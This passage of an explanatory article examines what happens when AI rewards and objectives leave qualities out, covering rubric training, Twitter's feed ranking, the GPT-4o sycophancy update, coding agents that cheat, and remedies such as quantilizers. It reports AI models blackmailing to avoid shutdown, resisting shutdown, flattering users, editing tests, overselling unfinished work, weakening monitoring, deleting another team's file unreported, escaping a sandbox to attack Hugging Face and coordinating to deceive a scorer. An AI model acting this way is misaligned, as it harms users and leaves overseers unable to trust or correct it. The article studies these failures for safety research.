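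This reassurance does not apply when the proxy leaves out an attribute. If true value is the sum of an included part and a missing part, the proxy's error is the negative of the missing part. This error usually depends on true value, which violates the independence condition.

### Rubrics with gaps

Many recent experiments use rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Because a rubric is an additive value model in written form, researchers can check what it leaves out.

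In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated gaps in the rubric from errors by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models from different companies evaluate the answers.

With a weak judge, estimation error grew during training. In medicine, the three evaluators unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even the strong judge could apply only the criteria in the rubric. When the evaluators saw the medical rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 changed as follows:

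| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be misleading or long-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues found these gaps in existing rubrics rather than creating them, so the link between the gaps and the decline is only a correlation. They also ran each training configuration just once.

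*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the medical reward left out criteria that doctors had agreed on. After 300 steps of training on ordinary rubrics, the model Qwen3-4B rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those in the reward, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the doctors' criteria. This decline was neither graceful nor catastrophic, since the score dropped by about half but stayed well above zero. The model's answers also became four times as long. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

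The researchers attribute the loss more to adding up the criteria than to the missing ones. In a sum, the most important piece of advice may be one item among thirty, and an answer can omit it and make up the points with a few easy items. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. They then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, which makes each group a product instead of a sum. Training on this reward recovered about a third of the loss.

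Missing criteria could account for some of the remaining two-thirds or so of the loss. The researchers point out that the rubrics don't forbid burying the main advice or recommending a needless test. The harm also varied by subject. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but the trained model's writing and dialogue.

### Too little weight, or none for a while

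A rubric can include a quality and still give it too little weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. Some dimensions had many more criteria than others, and so more total weight, much as an objective gains weight when someone splits it into parts. As Qwen3-4B trained on these rubrics, its total reward kept rising but its score for communication style stagnated. Its scores on conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight on style, declined steadily.

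On a separate test of chat quality, the model started at 61.75, peaked at 70.79 and averaged 67.41 over the last third of training, a mild decline from the peak. Its score on a general medical test rose from 34.6 to 53.8. The model and the source of medical rubrics were the same as in the experiment where the doctors' score halved. Rubric training can therefore look successful or harmful depending on whether the test includes what the reward left out.

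Averaging the five dimensions equally, the obvious correction, lowered the late result to 64.76. Equal weights on the raw scores did not give the dimensions equal influence, because a dimension on which answers differ widely has more effect on which answer wins. When Xia and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same spread before averaging, the late average rose to 72.46. Decision analysts face the same problem when they assign a weight to an attribute without considering its range.

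Leaving criteria out can help if the omission keeps changing. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. When Xia and colleagues tried it, ignoring half the criteria raised the late chat score from 67.41 to 69.54. A model that neglects conciseness may gain from this while that criterion is left out, but lose when it returns. If the criterion is left out permanently, the model is never penalized for neglecting it.

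### Removing one term on purpose

The cleanest test is to train with the full reward, train again without one term, and compare the results on the quality that term rewarded. Researchers often do this to show that every term is necessary.

*LiveThinking* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions during livestreams, with a reward for correctness, helpfulness and brevity. Removing any one of the three from the reward lowered the model's score on it. Without the reward for helpfulness, the model became too cautious, avoiding false statements by giving less useful answers. Correctness also fell, from 91.5 under the full reward to 87.3, although it was still rewarded. In the theorems, by contrast, omitting one attribute frees resources for the others.

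Removing different reward terms can push a model toward opposite errors. The system in *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) decides which instructions in outside data to follow. It refused too much when trained without the reward for following harmless instructions, and complied too readily when trained without the reward for rejecting harmful ones. When trained without the reward for a correct structure, it still rejected nearly all harmful instructions but became much less useful.

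Most such tests compare the reduced reward only with the full one, so they measure value loss but do not show whether the model ended up worse than it began. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) includes figures for both comparisons. It studies a bias in which an AI agent explains the same outcome differently depending on whether it acted or only observed. The bias measured 5.4 after training with the full reward and 16.8 after training without the term that targeted it. The same model had scored 14.1 with special prompting but none of this training. Training without the term thus left the bias slightly worse than prompting alone, but nowhere near as bad as the theorems predict, since they have an omitted attribute ending at its floor.

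These experiments apply only moderate pressure, and the remaining terms may not have conflicted much with the missing one. Researchers are also more likely to publish a test in which every term mattered.

### Overlapping rewards

There is much less evidence about counting a quality twice. The best comes from Xia and colleagues, who combined their chat rubric with a reward model trained on people's overall preferences. The two overlap because people also prefer answers that are accurate and follow instructions.

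| Reward | Average chat score late in training |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.41 |
| Preference model alone | 77.08 |
| Sum of the two | 78.12 |
| Preference model added as a further dimension | 78.13 |
| The same, with overlap removed | 79.58 |

To remove the overlap, the researchers used the rubric scores to predict the preference score and kept only the part that the rubric did not explain. This added about 1.5 points, so the double counting had hurt performance, but much less than relying on the rubric alone did. Every combination of the two rewards did better than either reward alone.

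Removing double counting may not account for all of those 1.5 points. The procedure also removed overlaps among the rubric's own dimensions. It then stretched what remained of the preference score to the same spread as the others, which gave extra weight to the qualities the rubric had left out, so the improvement could come partly from filling those gaps. The researchers tested the method on only one subject, with one language model.

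### What a model does where training is silent

Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 on the doctors' criteria before the medical experiment rewarded it for anything. Language models learn from vast amounts of text before developers start to shape their behaviour, and this pretraining can give them qualities, good or bad, that the later training doesn't address.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case of the second kind. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use, but in the tests they could act on their own. The training lacked a type of situation, not a term in the reward. The researchers concluded that Claude had fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn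 against people. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
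| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little unless the examples included good reasons. Conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, with a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial, and misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles.

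The advice also gave the best overall result on a broader set of audits. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve behaviour on the held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A model could therefore score low for misbehaviour on the original test and still misbehave in other situations.

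Whether a filled-in quality survives depends on what later training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues used documents to teach a smaller Claude model about Anthropic's principles, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The benefits of the documents lasted, but this reward favoured the same qualities. The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in settings that encourage it. The medical rubrics were such a setting because they rewarded extra material, and the quality Qwen3-4B started with fell by more than half.

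## Deployed systems with incomplete objectives

In a training experiment, researchers usually know what the reward leaves out because they wrote the reward or can read its rubric. Companies rarely publish the full objectives behind their products, so anyone studying a failure in a deployed product has to infer the objective from the product's behavior. Three cases offer enough detail to try this: a social media feed, a chatbot update, and AI agents that cheat on their assigned tasks.

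### Twitter's engagement ranking

Twitter, now called X, orders posts in its main feed by how likely the user is to engage with them. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post, sharing it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Users' stated preferences had much less influence. Platforms collect survey answers and clicks on "Show less" buttons, but they have far less of this data than engagement data, and it is harder to predict.

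Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the difference this makes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

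| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than a chronological one about 70% of the time, and the reader would prefer the chronological one about 55% of the time. The algorithm's political tweets were therefore a good deal angrier but only slightly less welcome. Across all tweets, users liked its choices marginally better than the chronological ones, so by their own ratings the ranking as a whole did no harm.

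The effect on society could be larger or smaller than these ratings suggest. If angry tweets reach more people, users may learn to write more of them, which a two-week snapshot cannot detect. On the other hand, in a 2023 study, Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side over periods of up to three months.

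Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see tweets like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Ranking by stated wishes instead of engagement created a different gap, since most people don't ask to see their opponents' views. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

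Twitter users could avoid the ranking by switching to the chronological feed, as Milli and colleagues note in their 2023 preprint, but the company had not fixed the ranking itself by late 2024. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users that autumn. They compared how people ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed reflected their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

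The weights may explain part of this. People often reply to a post in order to argue with it, and replies matched users' values much less closely than likes or reposts did. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other engagement had been likes, replies would have made up about two-thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 engagement events, and they say this explanation still needs an experimental test.

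It is also debatable whether the objective was incomplete by the company's standards. Twitter's own randomized experiments found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, which a company that sells advertising has good reason to want. But the trade-off between engagement and reducing hostility may be milder than it looks. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which showing hostile posts lower in the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

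### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause.

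OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

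A new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.6 lower on user feedback, and the two tie on everything else. The flattering answer then wins if the weight on feedback is more than half the weight on the primary signal. OpenAI has not published its weights. OpenAI already took into account whether users liked the answers, so the new signal may also have counted approval twice.

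So the reward probably still included something that discouraged flattery, but with too little weight. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, but none of the evaluations required before release tracked it.

The other checks were poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the new signal was based on the same feedback, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

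The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained that the model was obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the obsequiousness. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

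The size of the harm is much harder to establish. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not report how many answers were sycophantic or what users did as a result. Its explanation of the cause is also provisional. Many of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but it did not report retraining the model without the feedback signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

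### Agents that cheat on tasks

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits software on its own. Developers often judge its work with automatic tests, which it can pass without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes two ways to do this: writing a program that contains the expected answers to the test cases, or editing the files that hold the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that when a task is to fix an old bug in public software, an agent can also look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

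Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
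|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that is far too narrow to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

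In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, which stores files that programmers reuse when they build software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. It completed the task but sacrificed something the task didn't cover. This gap could lie in the instruction as much as in the training, since a person who asks for more space may not think to mention the other team.

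A cheating rate has the same weakness as a hit rate, because it counts failures without measuring how much harm they do. Deleting a colleague's file could waste an afternoon or a month. Tests that offer an easy way to cheat may also produce higher rates than everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, examined about 8,600 transcripts of coding agents in real use. In the public transcripts, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, for example by declaring unfinished work done, and seriously weakened a monitoring or review process without the user's permission in 1.9%. In Transluce's own transcripts, the rates were 0.1% and zero. Gray Swan tested different behaviours, so its figures are not directly comparable with these.

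The usual explanation is that training rewarded agents for passing tests and gave little or no weight to how they passed. This is an inference, because the companies do not publish their training rewards, but some evidence supports it. NIST warns that reinforcement learning can lead models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward, and says developers have seen this on coding tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. In a more direct test, Anthropic trained a large model on many of its own real training tasks that had exploitable flaws, and the model learned to cheat (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026).

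The same behaviour could also come from a reward that does penalize cheating but relies on a checker that often misses it. A better checker might fix that measurement error without any new attribute. An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether the reward leaves out cheating or the checker misses it. Ignorance of the rules is a less likely cause, at least for some models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway.

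People have found most of the cheating by reading transcripts and running tests, but one incident came to light because it harmed another company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

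Developers have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models do far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the year's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra also warns that a model may do well on alignment tests only because it has learned to game them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes gaming less likely to explain its own figures.

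### Limited pressure and human correction

These cases show that incomplete or badly weighted objectives cause trouble in real products, and the first and third give some idea of how much trouble they cause at current levels of optimization. The controlled experiments isolate a single missing attribute, but none of these cases does. Twitter's ranking did give users' stated wishes a small weight, OpenAI changed several things at once, and nobody outside the companies knows what the agents' rewards contained.

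Twitter's algorithm also applied limited optimization pressure. On any given day, it can only choose among posts that people have already written, much as the renter chooses among existing apartments. It made political tweets less welcome by 0.18 standard deviations, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's hypothetical recommender drives every omitted attribute to zero. Coding agents are closer to the setting of the theorems because they can change files and create new states of the system they work on. An omission could therefore do more harm as agents improve, even if they cheat no more often. The AI Security Institute similarly warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage when they succeed.

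In all three cases, people could observe the harm and intervene. Twitter's users could switch feeds, OpenAI could restore its previous model, and developers could retrain agents or release better ones. The theorems assume that nobody intervenes while the system optimizes, so a mild outcome in these cases is weak evidence about a system that people cannot monitor or stop. Known cases are also a biased sample, because people report an omission only after it causes visible harm.

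## Methods that limit the damage

In those three cases, people corrected the system only after the harm was visible. Decision analysts try to find a missing attribute before anyone acts on the model's recommendation. Alignment researchers have also proposed ways to reduce the harm from optimizing an incomplete objective when nobody notices what is missing.

### Testing whether a gap would change the choice

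An analyst who suspects that an attribute is missing can use the flip condition to work out how much weight it would need to change the recommendation. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) describes similar checks for uncertain weights and scores. The analyst gives each number a range and looks for an option that wins for every combination of values within the ranges. If there is none, the analyst calculates each option's maximum loss of value, the most by which any other option could beat it.

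Salo and Hämäläinen do not apply this to missing attributes, but an analyst could include an unidentified attribute by letting its scores be anything from 0 to 1 and capping its weight. For the renter who has forgotten quiet and is about to choose apartment A, the results are:

| Highest plausible weight of the missing attribute | Maximum loss from choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 |
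| 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 |

A renter can sign the lease if they are sure that no missing attribute is worth more than 0.10, but should spend longer on the list if they think one could be worth 0.40. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend using the measure to decide whether more questions are worth the effort. They are wary of using it to choose an option, because adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two.

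Varying the weights already in the model is a more common test, but it can miss an omitted criterion. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance from 2024, gives an example with four criteria in which option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight on the second criterion from 50% to 60%, and adjusting the others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. A fifth criterion that nobody had thought of could also put C ahead with a weight of just over 6%, if C were the best option on it and A the worst, but reweighting the original four would not reveal it.

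### Treating the model as provisional

People sometimes sense that a recommendation is wrong before they can say why. In the method Phillips (1984) describes in *A theory of requisite decision models*, analysts build a model with the people who have to decide, show them the result, and use any unease to develop the model further. When no new intuitions arise, the model is "requisite", meaning sufficient to solve the problem at hand.

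In the toaster example in *Multi-criteria analysis*, the family's model ranked the Tefal first with 70 points and a Kenwood second with 61. When Fred and his wife Jane went to look at both, Jane worried that the Tefal was too long for their small kitchen. The magazine they had used gave no dimensions, so the model left out size. Fred also liked the Kenwood's warming rack, and they bought the Kenwood.

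If the Kenwood were the best toaster for size and the Tefal the worst, a weight of about 0.09 on size would be enough to justify the family's choice. But raising the weight on the warming rack from 0.15 to 0.23 would also have been enough. Unease can therefore come from a wrong weight as well as a missing attribute, and the family did not recalculate to find out which. Jane noticed the problem only when she saw the toaster itself, although she had already seen the table of scores and the magazine's small photographs.

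People can abuse this method by inventing an objective that favours the option they already wanted. To guard against this, an analyst can score every option on the new objective and ask whether the group would still want that objective if it favoured a different option. Phillips suggests involving a neutral specialist and people with a variety of views, and making good use of their disagreements. Sometimes the unease does not come from a missing objective. *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that it may even grow if the model proves sound and its results are unwelcome.

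### Unease about an AI system's answers

A developer could do something similar by asking people which of two answers is better overall, without showing them the reward. When people prefer the answer with the lower reward, the developer would look for a quality that explains the preference and add it to the reward.

In a 2026 rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, ratings fell most for conciseness when the judges did not see the rubric. A developer would have known from such a comparison what to add first, although the judges in this experiment were language models. Also in 2026, Xia and colleagues put overall judgments directly into the reward by adding a preference model to their chat rubric, and these judgments accounted for most of the improvement.

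A developer also has to act on the unease. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company did not act on them. Under Phillips's method, those doubts would have been a reason to keep working until someone could explain them.

The method is harder to apply to an AI system than to a shortlist of toasters. People can read only a small share of a system's answers, so they may never see a rare but terrible one. They also cannot feel uneasy about an effect the answer does not show, such as what a user does a week later.

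### Holding the omitted attributes constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose methods for when the proxy remains incomplete. In the simplest, the system must leave every omitted attribute at its starting level. The proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels, so it equals true utility in every state the system can reach, and any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is their Proposition 2.

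In Neth's example, a person starts with happiness and beauty both at 3, and beauty has a floor of −100. If the system maximizes happiness alone, the person ends with a utility of −95.68. If the system must keep beauty at 3, that takes 8 of the 20 units of resource and leaves 12 for happiness. Happiness then rises to 3.58 and utility to 6.58, close to the best attainable 6.64. The floor doesn't affect this result because beauty stays at 3.

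The method preserves existing conditions, so it cannot repair past neglect. If beauty had started at −50, the system would have to leave it there, and utility could not rise above −45.68.

It is also hard to tell a system not to affect things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalizing changes to the world as a whole. In 2017, for example, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing the likely states of the world with those expected if the system had never existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

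### Revising the proxy at intervals

In their other approach, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Regular checks are not enough to guarantee any benefit, because the system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. By Proposition 3, the best outcome the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the system off immediately.

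Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one and wastes none of the resources this frees. They also assume that the person can choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. They prove (Theorem 3) that if the proxy includes only these attributes, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to where it began.

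Suppose each included attribute yields more than some amount α per unit of resource, and each omitted one yields less than α. Moving a unit from an omitted attribute to an included one then gains more than it loses. The yields change as the state changes, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance moved, while the gain grows in proportion to the distance, so the gain exceeds the error for small enough moves.

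In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). The starting levels of 2, 2, 6 and 7 give sensitivities of 0.25 for revenue and engagement, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. The designers were therefore right to begin with revenue and engagement. If diversity and well-being fall in proportion, revenue and engagement reach the same level as diversity at 4.8. True utility is then 19.95 out of a possible 20. Beyond this point the theorem no longer supports the original proxy, and the designers should reconsider it or stop. In the original example they did neither, and utility fell to 14.1.

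The guarantee holds only near the state where the person chose the proxy, so the person must also check again before the system leaves that region (Proposition 4). A system that changes the world ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often.

### Combining the two methods

Neither method alone guarantees the best outcome, but by Proposition 5 a combination of them does. At each interval, the proxy includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the system holds all the others constant. Resources then move from where they do the least good to where they do the most. For the recommender, this takes four rounds:

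| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 17.00 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | 5.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement, diversity | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.00 |

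The proof relies on the same compactness condition as the theorem about unlimited harm. It also requires that further improvements in an attribute never become more valuable or take fewer resources as the attribute rises.

Neth objects that these methods require the measurements that people lacked when they turned to a proxy. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also measure true utility to find the sensitivities, and they need to know an attribute's level to hold it constant. In the table, for example, the proxy includes community well-being from the first round, although it is the hardest of the four attributes to measure.

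The objection is weaker against Theorem 3, which only requires people to know which attributes are currently most sensitive. The designers of a platform with a thriving community and hardly any income might know this without measuring well-being precisely. They would still have to notice when the order changed, and they could not rank an attribute they had never thought of.

In 2026, Xia and colleagues tried rubric dropout, which varies the proxy without measuring any sensitivities. It brought only a modest gain, and every criterion was already on the list.

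### Stopping when true value falls

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, in which people optimize the best proxy they have and watch only whether things are getting better or worse overall. When true value starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They do not have to measure any particular attribute or say how much worse things have become. But they give up any guarantee of reaching the best state, and if true value falls from the beginning, they will end up slightly worse off than they started. Neth notes that Karwowski and colleagues proposed a similar form of early stopping for reinforcement learning in 2024.

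The loss depends on how soon people notice. Suppose the system has reached the best state for happiness and beauty, the floor on beauty is −100, and beauty now falls by one unit a week as the freed resources go to happiness. Utility falls by 0.4 if people stop the system after one week, by 4.0 after five weeks, and by 9.0 after ten. The first week's loss is relatively small because the freed resources still raise happiness a good deal, whereas later they add almost nothing.

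People may notice a problem late because the effects of optimization take time to appear, or because they cannot observe what has declined. They also have to identify the cause. Neth points out that stopping the system would be a mistake if it were doing good while a natural disaster reduced true value. Good luck elsewhere could also hide the harm the system is doing.

OpenAI could roll back the GPT-4o update quickly because users saw the flattery and the company still had the previous model. But switching off an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

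The strategy also fails if the system prevents people from stopping it. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though Neth considers it unclear how much of this was role-play. Neth still thinks it is probably easier to build a system that people can switch off than to construct the best proxy for every state.

### Quantilizers

The methods described so far depend on people measuring or noticing something. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, instead limits from the start how hard the system optimizes. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. If its objective leaves out market crashes, it may cause one.

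A quantilizer for this task would start with what ordinary traders do. Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary trader takes action a. The system ranks the actions by the proxy, here expected profit, and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to D(a). If q is 0.01, it behaves like an ordinary trader whose every action is in the top 1% for expected profit.

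Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and all the others drop to zero, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy does not count, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

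The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary trading plan in a million causes a crash and q is 0.01, the chance that the quantilizer causes a crash is at most 1 in 10,000. A system that maximized profit would cause a crash every time if the most profitable plan led to one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected every apple.

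Penalizing KL divergence does not provide this protection. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, one answer's reward was far too high, and training made that answer ten million times as likely while barely increasing KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could make it at most 1,000 times as likely, which would add only 0.001 to the average reward instead of 10.

Best-of-n sampling similarly limits the expected harm to at most n times that of sampling a single answer. The system can choose a harmful answer only if it is among the n generated, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of generating it in a single sample.

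### When the limit is too weak to help

The limit is useful only if ordinary behaviour rarely does the harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. A renter's forgotten attribute may well fail this test. Suppose the average apartment is halfway between the quietest and the noisiest, so the average shortfall in quiet is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's expected shortfall is at most 5, but no apartment can have a shortfall above 1, so the limit rules nothing out.

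Repeated decisions also weaken the method. If a system makes ten decisions in a row with q set to 0.1, a particular harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a good model of the plans people ordinarily follow.

Hidden benefits cause a different problem, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out. If ordinary actions have hidden benefits of up to c as well as hidden harms, and the average net harm is k, the quantilizer's expected net harm can be as high as

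[k + (1 − q)c] / q

With k at 1 and q at 0.1, the bound on expected harm is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 28 if they can be as large as 2. Benefits among the other 90% of actions can cancel out serious harms in the top 10%, so the average over all actions looks better than the average over those the quantilizer will choose from. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer's guarantee is weaker than the one from imitating people, and may not exist.

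Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. The quantilizers learned by imitating the recorded human attempts that scored highest on the proxy.

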